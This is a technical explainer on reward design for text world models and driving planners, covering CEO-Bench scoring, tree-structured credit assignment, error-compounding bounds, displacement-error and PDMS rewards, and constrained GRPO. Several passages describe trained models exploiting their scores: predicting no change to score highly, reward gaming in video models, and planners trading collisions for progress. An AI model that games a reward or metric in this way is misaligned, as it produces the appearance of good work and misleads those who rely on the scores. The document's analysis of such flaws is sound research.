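A text world model predicts what an agent will read after it acts. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model, latent-SR, that predicts in three stages. It first encodes the history as a list of facts. Then, given all the future actions at once, it writes the changes each action will cause. An ordinary program applies these changes and leaves every other fact as it was. Finally, the model decodes the resulting state into the text the agent would read.

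One of their test environments is CEO-Bench, a simulated company. Each step is a week in which an agent sets the price, the capacity and the spending on operations and development. The score covers four quantities, which are cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues:

SE = 1 − average of min(1, |predicted − true| / max(100, |true|))

Wang and colleagues multiply it by 100. Because of the floor of 100, errors on small numbers lower the score only slightly. If the company has 20 open issues and the model predicts none, the model loses only 5 points out of 100. Because of the cap, errors above 100% lower the score no more than an error of 100% does.

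The training reward is

format × (α₁ × final quality + α₂ × gain + α₃ × intermediate quality)

The format factor is zero for malformed output. Final quality is the score of the last prediction. Gain is how much this prediction outscores one that the same model made directly from the raw history, or zero if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues computed the raw-history predictions in advance and kept them fixed, which prevented the model from increasing the gain by making those predictions worse. Intermediate quality is the average score of the observations decoded from the states along the way.

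To assign credit, training samples a tree of rollouts. Each encoding leads to several transitions (the lists of changes), and each transition leads to several decodings. Every complete rollout receives a reward, and each earlier choice receives the average reward of the rollouts below it. GRPO then compares each choice only with the alternatives that share the same parent. Here is an example with two options at each stage:

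| Encoding | Transition | Rewards of its two decodings | Transition's average | Encoding's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| A | A2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | B1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| B | B2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Ordinary GRPO would compare the rollout that earned 0.7 with the average reward of all eight, 0.55, and reinforce all of its tokens. The tree reinforces encoding A and transition A1 but discourages the rollout's decoding, because the other decoding of the same state earned 0.9. Within a transition, however, all the changes share one advantage, so if only the change for week 3 is wrong, the update doesn't penalize it separately.

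Wang and colleagues first trained the model by distillation, using only examples written by GPT-5.2 that ended in good predictions. They then added the parts of the reward one at a time. The averages in the table cover six horizons from one to ten weeks.

| Training | 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 92.59 | 85.21 | 75.21 | 83.49 |
| Distillation, then reward for final quality | 92.82 | 87.53 | 76.76 | 84.86 |
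| … plus gain | 93.01 | 87.96 | 80.98 | 86.58 |
| … plus intermediate quality | 93.76 | 88.07 | 81.73 | 87.35 |
| Reward for final quality, no distillation | 91.96 | 68.36 | 28.98 | 61.12 |

Without distillation, the reward worked about as well as the other methods at one week but failed at ten weeks. Wang and colleagues explain that malformed or uninformative states can dominate early rollouts and hide the learning signal.

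Writing out the intermediate changes helped more than rewarding the intermediate states. With the same final-quality and gain rewards, the version that wrote out each change averaged 86.58, compared with 83.53 for a version that predicted the final state directly. Rewarding the intermediate states added another 0.77. These comparisons rest on 128 target weeks from 67 simulated companies, so the smaller differences are less certain.

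### Copying as a high-scoring strategy

A forecaster that ignores the agent's actions and repeats the company's latest figures scores 90.11 on CEO-Bench at one week. The full latent-SR model scores only 3.65 points higher, and a model trained to predict directly from the raw history scores lower, at 89.04. At ten weeks, the copying forecaster scores 59.20 and latent-SR scores 81.73. Little changes in a week, so scoring only short horizons mostly rewards predicting no change.

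Wang and colleagues varied only how far ahead the model had to predict and kept the target weeks the same, so the drop in the copying score doesn't come from harder targets.

The text-game results in *RLVR-World* show a similar effect. The model predicts the state of a game after an action, and many actions leave the state unchanged. In the table, supervised training means training the model to imitate correct worked answers. The first reward is 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The tailored reward adds credit for individual properties, especially those that should change.

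| Model | State unchanged | State changed | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| Tailored reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4 | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the action changed nothing. With the tailored reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4 overall, but it remained about 18 points behind when the action had an effect. The percentages also imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always answered "no change" would score slightly higher than the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

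Wu and colleagues had already removed many of the unchanged cases, which originally made up more than 85% of the training data. Putting more of them back improved accuracy on unchanged cases but reduced it on changed ones. For a second task, predicting how a web page responds to a click, they based the reward on the list of items that changed rather than on the whole page. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so this removes most of the reward the model could get by copying the page.

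### How small errors add up in a plan

A planner uses a world model to estimate the return of each plan, and errors in the model can make a bad plan look good. The standard bound on the effect of these errors assumes that the model and the real environment start in the same state. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event, and can be read as the chance that the model's next state differs from the real one.

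After k steps, the chance that the two rollouts have separated is at most kε. If every step reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point is therefore wrong by at most kε. The first of H rewards depends on the shared starting state and has no error, so the total error in the return is at most

0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = ε × H(H − 1)/2

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a bound of this form. With ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 over 10 steps and 1.9 over 20, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overestimate the plan it chooses and underestimate the best one.

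The quadratic growth comes from adding up the step rewards. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a single final reward between 0 and 1. The simulation error then adds at most Hε, and never more than 1, to any error in judging the final state.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it linear and says this is generally the best one can hope for. Both can be right, because the largest possible return also grows with the horizon. As a share of that maximum, the error in the example rises only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

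*A Note on Loss Functions* suggests that the underlying problem may be the single-step prediction. The theory assumes that the model usually produces states that could occur. A model trained on squared error may instead produce an average that never occurs, and then ε is close to 1 from the first step.

The bound is also pessimistic because it applies the largest error to every state, even those the plan never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states that the policy visits inside the model. The simple sum also counts separation more than once, even though two rollouts can first separate only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter bound that grows less than proportionally with the one-step error.

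Most importantly, the bound treats any difference between states as a complete loss, while many environments forgive small differences. Suppose that states are positions, each prediction is off by at most a distance d, and each step multiplies an existing gap by at most L. After k steps the gap is at most

d × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Over ten steps, this is less than 2d for L = 0.5, 10d for L = 1 and about 113d for L = 1.5. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the error in return for deterministic environments of this kind. With an unlimited horizon, its bound requires the discount factor times L to be below 1. Here L includes how the policy's actions change when the state is slightly different.

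*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a similar bound for environments made of connected parts, such as a set of tools that call one another. The bound holds when one-step errors are bounded and rewards change smoothly with the state. With no discount and a growth factor of 1, it also contains H(H − 1)/2.

The growth factor had a large effect in their experiments. On the densest random networks, a basic graph model's squared error reached about 2 × 10³¹ after 32 steps, while two other designs stayed near 0.0006.

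### Testing with a false fact and a different plan

Wang and colleagues measured error propagation directly by editing the encoded state to include the false claim that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. They compared latent-SR with a recursive model, which predicts one week at a time and reads its own previous state before each step.

The false fact lowered the recursive model's score by 11.1 points on average. The drop was 8.0 points at one week and 12.0 at ten but did not rise steadily in between, so the error persisted without growing much. The distilled version of latent-SR dropped 5.4 points, and the fully trained version dropped 1.7. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect on either model. The distilled version is the fairer comparison because the recursive model was never trained with the gain and intermediate rewards.

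Trajectory rewards did not remove the weakness of recursion. When both models had the same training, latent-SR led by 2.3 points after distillation and by 3.1 points after further training on final quality.

A model could pass the false-fact test by giving little weight to such facts, including true ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether predictions respond to the agent's actions. They continued each of 60 simulated companies in three ways: with aggressive growth, with cost cutting and with no special instruction. The model was given the actions from one continuation and predicted its outcome. They measured how much closer the prediction was to that outcome than to the other two, then subtracted the result for a forecaster that wasn't given the actions.

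The full latent-SR model had a statistically significant median margin of 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. Before Wang and colleagues added the reward for intermediate states, the margin was about zero. This reward raised average accuracy by less than a point, but without it the model's predictions didn't reliably reflect the actions.

The response was still weak. One company had $811,000 in cash, and aggressive growth reduced this to about $250,000 in ten weeks. Latent-SR predicted $595,000, a fall less than two-fifths as large as the actual one. Wang and colleagues also gave the model the actions from a different continuation. This lowered its score by only about half a point on average, and for many companies the score didn't change.

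This test requires a simulator that can restart from the same week. A recorded video shows only what followed the actions someone took. *WorldCycle* (2026) points out that the correct later state is unknown for an arbitrary sequence of actions, so a reward can't penalize the error directly. *WorldCompass* (2026) scores each generated clip on whether it follows the requested action and on how good it looks. If the reward measured only looks, a sharp video that ignored the action could score well. *WorldCompass* reports that combining the two rewards suppresses reward gaming.

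## Driving planners rewarded for staying close to a recorded path

A driving planner takes camera images and the car's recent movement and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds, as a list of positions at regular time intervals, called waypoints. Developers have many recordings of human driving, so the easiest way to score a plan is to measure how far it is from the path the human driver took. As with video world models, the score compares a prediction with a recording, but here the prediction is also a decision about where to steer.

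This kind of scoring is open loop, meaning that the next images come from the human's recorded drive, whatever path the planner proposes. In closed loop, the car follows the plan, in a simulator or on a road, so the next images depend on where it went. Open-loop training needs no simulator, but the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes.

Many recent planners are vision-language-action models, which are language models that read images and output a path, often after some written reasoning. Developers first train them to imitate recorded drives. They then apply GRPO, which samples several paths for the same scene and reinforces the ones closer to the recording.

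### ADE and FDE

Let p̂ᵢ be the planned position at waypoint i, pᵢ the recorded position and N the number of waypoints. The average and final displacement errors are

ADE = (1/N) × Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|, summed over i = 1, …, N

FDE = |p̂_N − p_N|

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose a plan follows the right road but drives 1 metre per second too fast, with a waypoint every 0.1 seconds for 6.4 seconds. Its error grows steadily to 6.4 metres, so its FDE is 6.4 metres and its ADE is 3.25 metres.

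Both measures ignore the direction of an error, so a plan that ends a metre too far along an empty lane scores the same as one that ends a metre to the side and hits a parked car.

### Four ways to turn distance into reward

*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward, negative average displacement error (−ADE). Its model, LCDrive, predicts the results of possible moves before it outputs a path of 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds.

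Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, takes logarithms, so that each further unit of error costs less than the one before:

−log(1 + ADE) − log(1 + FDE)

Dou (2026), in *FIRE-VLA*, uses an inverse of the squared error, with six waypoints over three seconds:

1 / (1 + average of |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|²)

The fourth reward comes from Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*. Their model, AD-Memo, writes short notes about the traffic and reads them later. Its driving reward is −0.2 × ADE, with a floor of −1 reached at an ADE of 5 metres.

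The table gives each reward for a plan whose waypoints are all off by the same distance. Oh measures positions in the camera image rather than in metres, so its row shows only the shape of the curve.

| Reward | 0.5 m | 2 m | 8 m | Gain from cutting 8 m to 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ADE | −0.5 | −2 | −8 | 1 |
| Logarithms of ADE and FDE | −0.81 | −2.20 | −4.39 | 0.24 |
| Inverse of one plus squared error | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
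| −0.2 × ADE, floor at −1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |

GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so the relative spacing of the rewards matters more than their size. The inverse reward therefore produces full-sized advantages even for a group with errors of 7, 8 and 9 metres. Under AD-Memo's reward, all three plans score −1, so the model learns nothing about driving from the group.

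Mixed groups show the effect of the curve's shape. Here are the advantages for four plans with errors of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16 metres:

| Reward | 0.5 m | 2 m | 8 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ADE | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.23 | −1.54 |
| Logarithms of ADE and FDE | 1.30 | 0.57 | −0.60 | −1.27 |
| Inverse of one plus squared error | 1.68 | −0.17 | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| −0.2 × ADE, floor at −1 | 1.35 | 0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

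With −ADE, training pushes hardest against the worst plan. With the inverse, it reinforces only the best plan and treats errors of 8 and 16 metres almost alike. (LCDrive's training subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so groups with large errors also cause larger updates.)

Dou's results show that a reward that levels off at large errors can hide how large those errors are. He compared ordinary GRPO with a version that adds a training signal for groups in which every plan is poor. In those groups, a frozen copy of the model is given the recorded future path, and the model is trained to match the copy's token probabilities. On 6,019 test examples from 150 recorded scenes, with four sampled plans per example, ordinary GRPO had a higher average reward than the modified version (0.637 against 0.616) but also a larger average error (1.85 metres against 1.50).

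Dou traces most of the difference in error to rare, severe failures. With ordinary GRPO, at least one of the four plans was off by more than 10 metres in 1.35% of the examples, compared with 0.83% with the extra help. The inverse reward is already below 0.01 at 10 metres, so a plan that misses by 100 metres scores less than 0.01 lower than one that misses by 10.

None of the four rewards checks whether the model's written reasoning is true, and Oh's total reward adds only a check of the output format. After reinforcement learning, his model's average error on curved paths was 4.83% of the image size, compared with 5.66% for the same base model trained only by imitation. But the share of its scene descriptions that contradicted human descriptions rose from 29.9% to 33.1%. Oh describes the new texts as shorter and more focused on hazards. That may explain why their wording overlaps less with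 the human descriptions, but it doesn't explain why they contradict them more often.

### Which seconds of the path count most

ADE gives every waypoint the same weight, but errors usually grow with time, so the last seconds dominate the total. A car replans several times a second and drives only the start of each plan. The Qwen team therefore gave extra weight to early waypoints in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model with a separate network for planning. For one of its three sources of training scenes, the reward consists only of displacement terms. Writing ADEₕ for the average error over the first h seconds, it is

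constant − (2.5 × ADE₁ + 1 × ADE₂ + 0.5 × ADE₃ + 0.25 × ADE₄ + 1 × ADE₅)

The constant has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. There are ten waypoints per second. A waypoint in the first second is part of all five averages, so each metre of error there costs

2.5/10 + 1/20 + 0.5/30 + 0.25/40 + 1/50 = 0.343

A waypoint in the fifth second counts only in the last average, so a one-metre error there adds a penalty of 1/50 = 0.02. The first weight is about 17 times as large.

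The next table applies these weights to a plan with a steady speed error, whose distance from the recording grows in proportion to time.

| Second | Weight per waypoint | Share of the penalty under plain ADE | Share with Qwen-Drive's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 4% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.093 | 12% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.026 | 28% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.020 | 36% | 15% |

Even a factor of 17 therefore leaves the later seconds with most of the penalty for this kind of error.

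Oh's reward differs in one respect, giving the opposite priority by weighting the last of its 20 waypoints most heavily. That waypoint's error is included in the ADE and is also the entire FDE. When all waypoints have the same error, a small change in the last one's error therefore changes the reward 21 times as much as the same change at any other waypoint.

Measuring in the image works against this. On a flat road, a point's distance from the horizon in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. The stretch of road from 5 to 10 metres ahead takes up 55 times as much image height as the stretch from 50 to 55 metres ahead. A misjudged distance far down the road therefore has little effect on the reward.

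The way a model builds its path also affects how much each step matters. LCDrive outputs 64 small movements and adds them up, so an extra 10 centimetres in the first movement shifts all 64 waypoints and raises the ADE of an otherwise perfect plan by 10 centimetres. The same mistake in the last movement raises it by less than 2 millimetres. Training nevertheless gives every movement in the plan the same advantage.

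### When the driver might turn either way

A recording shows one path, even where the driver could reasonably have taken several. Suppose that nothing in the images reveals whether the driver will turn left, with probability 0.6, or right, with probability 0.4. In one dimension, let the left turn end at −10 and the right turn at +10. A plan that ends at c, somewhere between them, has an expected distance of

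0.6 × (c + 10) + 0.4 × (10 − c) = 10 + 0.2c

The expected distance is lowest at c = −10, where it is 8, so the best plan is to take the more likely turn. The expected squared distance is lowest at the mean, as it was for weather forecasts, and here the mean is c = −2, a path between the two roads. Unsquared distance is the safer choice in this example because it doesn't reward the planner for driving between the roads.

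Unsquared distance favours the median, however, which isn't always the most likely outcome. Suppose the driver turns left with probability 0.35, goes straight with probability 0.25 and turns right with probability 0.40. The expected distances are then 10.5 for a plan that turns left, 7.5 for one that goes straight and 9.5 for one that turns right. Going straight scores best, although the driver is least likely to do it.

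With AD-Memo's floor, the most likely turn, right, scores best instead. Misses of 10 metres and 20 metres both receive a penalty of 1, so the expected penalty equals the chance of being wrong, which is 0.65 for left, 0.75 for straight and 0.60 for right.

Dou's reward also favours the more likely turn, although it contains a squared error. In the 60/40 example, a plan for the left turn earns about 0.60 on average, while the plan at the mean is far from both roads and earns about 0.01. A squared error makes the mean the best plan only when the reward falls in proportion to that error.

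These rewards also narrow the range of plans, as accuracy rewards do for world models. In the 60/40 example, a planner that samples each turn at its true probability can lower its average error from 9.6 to 8 by always turning left. But this raises the expected error of the best of six plans from 0.42 to 8.

Yan and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary driving but not at junctions where every car must stop and then go in order of arrival (all-way stops). They sampled six plans per scene and measured errors in metres.

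| Test scenes | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-way stops | Average ADE of six plans | 2.121 | 1.866 |
| All-way stops | Best ADE of six plans | 1.049 | 0.951 |
| General driving | Average ADE of six plans | 2.011 | 1.864 |
| General driving | Best ADE of six plans | 1.005 | 1.091 |

The AD-Memo paper explains that the trained model concentrates on one intention, such as a left turn, and does badly when the driver turned right. At an all-way stop, the driver's intention is usually clear, so this does little harm. In general driving, versions of the model without AD-Memo's notes also got worse when judged by the best of six plans, which suggests that the reward caused the decline, not the notes.

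### Crediting a plan and a written note differently

AD-Memo keeps written notes of earlier events because four seconds of video from four cameras would take up 32,000 tokens. The planner needs some record of these events because the right path at an all-way stop, for example, may depend on which car arrived first several seconds ago. At regular intervals, the model writes a note, such as that the car on the left has reached the crossing, and then plans a path. The note is included in its later inputs. After the last step, the model answers a multiple-choice question about what the images showed.

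In each training rollout, the planner reads its own earlier notes, but the images and the car's past movement always come from the recording. Training is therefore closed loop only for the notes, which can affect every later step. The driving is open loop, so a planned path does not affect later steps.

The training algorithm, Da Capo, assigns credit accordingly. Let rⱼ be the driving reward at step j of n, and let q be 0.5 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

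credit for the plan at step j = rⱼ / n

credit for the note at step j = (rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ) / n + q

The note's credit includes its own step's driving reward because the model writes the note before the plan. The answer to the final question gets q alone. Take a rollout with three steps and a correct answer:

| Step | Driving reward | Credit for the plan | Credit for the note |
|---|---|---|---|
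| 1 | −0.1 | −0.033 | 0.267 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.133 | 0.300 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.067 | 0.433 |

A single reward for the whole rollout would give every output 0.267, including the poor plan at step 2. Da Capo takes each output's credit, subtracts the average for the same kind of output at the same step across this rollout and the others, and divides by the spread. The last note's higher credit therefore gives it no advantage over the first note.

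Yan and colleagues prove that, without the division, this rule gives the same policy gradient on average as one reward for the whole rollout. The proof extends the reward-to-go argument to every reward that an output cannot influence, whether earlier or later.

The proof requires that later inputs don't depend on earlier plans and that the model samples its rollouts independently from its current policy. The first condition fails in closed-loop driving. A plan that pulls out too early could cause a collision three steps later, and Da Capo would not penalize the plan for that collision.

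The result also doesn't cover the algorithm as Yan and colleagues use it, because they do divide by the spread. The division gives different steps different weights. The spread also depends on the sampled outputs themselves, so rewards that should cancel may no longer do so. They keep the division because rewards within a group can differ by 0.02 in one scene and by 1 in another, and without it the scenes with large errors would dominate. Their tests at all-way stops support the choice on most measures:

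| Training | Average ADE | Best ADE of six | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.121 | 1.049 | 45.99% |
| GRPO with one reward per rollout | 2.113 | 1.007 | 48.16% |
| Separate credit, no division by the spread | 1.952 | 0.942 | 50.91% |
| Separate credit, constant scaling | 1.911 | 0.943 | 51.57% |
| Da Capo | 1.866 | 0.951 | 51.66% |

Using one reward per rollout reduced the average error by less than a centimetre, whereas Da Capo reduced it by 25 centimetres. The test clips had about 20 scored steps each. In a rollout of that length, a plan's own reward makes up only about a twentieth of the average behind the shared advantage, and the other plans' rewards are noise for judging that plan.

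The notes reduced error less than the reinforcement learning did. After the same reinforcement learning, a version without notes had an average error of 1.952 metres at all-way stops and 1.883 in general driving, compared with AD-Memo's 1.866 and 1.864. The quality of the notes seems to be the main limit on answering questions. When the imitation-trained model read reference notes instead of its own, it answered 89.5% of the all-way-stop questions correctly. Reinforcement learning closed only a small part of the gap in accuracy between the model's own notes and the reference notes, and in general driving it didn't improve the answers at all.

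### Whether low displacement error means good driving

Open-loop scores can miss errors that build up. Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left in every plan. In open loop, each plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so each is off by only 10 centimetres. In closed loop, each plan starts where the last one left the car, so after 20 plans the car could be 2 metres too far left.

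A planner can also get a low displacement error without any information about the road, because cars mostly keep moving as they were. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration once matched the best planners' open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives.

Wang and colleagues collected published displacement errors on recordings and driving scores in a closed-loop simulator for seven planners. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score, 65.9. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score (p = 0.43), where a negative value means that planners with lower error tend to drive better. The correlation calculated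 from the seven pairs of values they list is about −0.14.

Neither figure is statistically significant, but seven planners are too few to rule out a useful relationship. With seven, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 in size to reach the usual 5% threshold.

For PDMS, a score from a short simulation that checks for collisions and progress, they found a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving (p = 0.002). This comparison used eight planners, only three of which were among the seven, and a different version of the closed-loop scoring. The two correlations therefore can't be compared directly, though the second is much stronger evidence of a link with closed-loop driving.

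Comparing different planners also makes it hard to separate the effect of the metric from differences in design. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, avoided this by testing updates to a single planner, PlanTF. They trained it further on seven groups of recorded drives, one after another, and compared the result with the original. They did this 12 times, varying the training method, the order of the groups and the random seed.

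All 12 runs ended with a worse closed-loop score than the original's, but 6 of them ended with a lower ADE. A company that released every update with a lower ADE would therefore have released six planners that scored worse when driving. In one of them, ADE improved from 3.56 to 3.03 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

Some of these losses are uncertain because the closed-loop score came from 56 simulated scenarios. For the update just described, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.182 to a gain of 0.036. Li and colleagues later retested eight final models, including this one, on more than ten times as many scenarios, and all eight scored below the planner they started from. The updates used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests ADE as a measure of driving, not as a reward.

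ADE was also misleading in the opposite direction for a second planner, Diffusion Planner. ADE got worse in all 12 runs, although the closed-loop score stayed about the same or rose slightly in several of them.

### Why designers keep a displacement term

Displacement error does catch large failures. In one update of Diffusion Planner, ADE rose from 2.98 to 11.17 metres and the closed-loop score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. Li and colleagues also found that ranking the PlanTF runs by change in ADE gave a similar order to ranking them by change in closed-loop score, although some runs beat the original on one measure but not the other. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures as models of one design grew, but not across designs. ADE may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for choosing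 between planners, but a small improvement in ADE doesn't prove that a planner drives better.

Displacement from the recorded path can also be computed for every recorded drive. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* uses displacement terms alone for one source of scenes, which has no other score for the task. Displacement can still separate plans when a simulated score doesn't. If all the plans in a group avoid a collision and make the same progress, their simulated scores are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them, but their distances from the recording still differ.

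The Qwen team combines the two kinds of score for its other sources. For one source, the reward is PDMS, which runs from 0 to 1, minus 0.2 for each metre of ADE. For another, it is a score from 0 to 10 based on human ratings of several possible paths, minus 2 for each metre of ADE. In both cases, a metre of average error lowers the reward by a fifth of the main score's range. The shared ADE term makes the learning signal comparable across all three sources, so that one planner can train on them together.

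At these weights, displacement can outweigh safety. A plan that follows the recording exactly but has a PDMS of 0 because of a collision gets a higher reward than a plan with a PDMS of 0.9 that averages 5 metres from the recording. Human drivers rarely crash in the recordings, so this conflict should be uncommon. A more common one arises at junctions where both turns are safe, because the displacement term penalizes the turn the driver didn't take.

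## Driving planners rewarded with a simulated driving score

A simulator can check for collisions, which displacement error doesn't measure. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that simulates each plan and scores the result. Developers now also use the benchmark's score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), as a training reward.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The planner receives one scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A controller, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), then steers and accelerates a simple model of a car to follow that path. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner never replans during the four seconds. The scorer evaluates the path the simulated car drove, which can differ from the planner's output.

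PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it causes one with a static object, and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays inside the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. EP is progress along the route, from 0 to 1. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car never comes too close to hitting something, and C is 1 if its acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed comfort limits. A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero.

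Take a plan with progress of 0.8 that is otherwise perfect, and change one other term at a time:

| Plan | Calculation | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 0.8, the rest perfect | (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.917 |
| Fails the comfort limits | (4 + 5 + 0) / 12 | 0.750 |
| Comes too close to another car | (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.500 |
| Hits a static object | 0.5 × 0.917 | 0.458 |
| Leaves the road | 0 × 0.917 | 0 |

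PDMS is a non-additive trajectory reward. Driving off the road for half a second receives the same penalty as driving off it for four seconds, and the score doesn't show when the car left the road.

The scorer measures progress against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the true positions of everything in the scene. A plan that gets at least as far as PDM-Closed earns full progress, and driving further adds nothing. If neither the plan nor PDM-Closed gets more than five metres, every plan that passes the gates earns full progress, so a car loses nothing by waiting in a queue. A planner therefore scores highest by keeping up with PDM-Closed while staying inside every limit, even if only barely.

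### What the gates do to learning

If every plan in a GRPO group leaves the road, every reward is 0 and the planner learns nothing from the scene, even if one plan only puts a wheel over the kerb while another also hits a pedestrian.

The gates also make good plans fragile. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to generate paths that match a requested score. They found that high-scoring paths tend to lie at the edge of what the gates allow, and that requesting higher scores at first made the driving worse. As part of their remedy, they replaced the pass/fail labels for projected time to collision and for staying on the road with values for each time step.

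*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) stops multiplying the weighted average by the gates during training. Its method, Constrained GRPO, keeps the weighted average as the reward and turns the gates into constraints, with a target of 99% of plans satisfying each one. Training raises a constraint's weight while more than 1% of plans violate it and lowers the weight when fewer do.

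The method normalizes each component within the group before adding the results. The four plans below all score zero under the gates. The last column gives the combined advantage from the two rules, each weighted one half, and excludes the main reward.

| Plan | No collision | On the road | Gated reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.79 |
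| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Plan B broke both rules, and the update now discourages it more than the others. Plan C ranks highest because fewer plans in this group stayed on the road than avoided a collision.

Adding the components first and normalizing the sum would distort the weights, because each component's influence would be its weight times its spread, divided by the spread of the sum. If the main reward varies by 0.05 within a group and a rule varies by 0.5, the rule would have ten times the influence at equal weights. Raising one weight would also change the spread of the sum, and therefore the influence of every other component.

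Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, using a harder set of NAVSIM scenes. The table shows EPDMS, a later version of PDMS with more gates and more averaged terms. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position. The last three columns are for stage 1.

| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | No collision | On the road | Progress |
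|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the gated score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| GRPO on an equally weighted sum | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum normalized | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, parts normalized | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO with the same constraints | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

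Training directly on the gated score made that score worse, as the planner made more progress but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gates wiping out the learning signal, but the equally weighted sum has no gates and did even worse. A fixed sum lets the planner trade a collision for progress. The constrained versions prevent this by increasing the penalty weight on a rule for as long as the planner keeps breaking it. PPO also did well with constraints, so the adjustable weights seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm. None of the methods reached 99% road compliance on these hard scenes.

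Gates don't always stop a planner from learning. Two other planners, ReCogDrive and NoRD, were trained with PDMS itself as the reward, and their PDMS scores rose.

### When a crash counts little more than a rough ride

GRPO can also neglect safety in groups where some plans pass the gates. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on nuPlan, a benchmark with 15-second closed-loop simulations. Their reward multiplies safety gates by a weighted sum at each time step, and they credit each movement with its reward-to-go.

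Before reinforcement learning, nearly 80% of the groups of plans contained no safety violation. The plans in these groups differed only in things like comfort, but GRPO still gave them full-sized advantages because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose four safe plans in one scene earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, while in another scene one plan crashes and earns 0 and the other three earn 0.90. GRPO then penalizes the 0.90 plan in the first scene more than three-quarters as heavily as the crash.

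| Plan | Advantage under GRPO | Difference from the mean, divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least comfortable safe plan (0.90) | −1.34 | −0.3 |
| Crash (0) | −1.73 | −6.75 |

Under GRPO, the crash counts only 1.3 times as much as the slightly rough ride. Tang and colleagues divide by a fixed constant instead, which makes the crash count 22.5 times as much.

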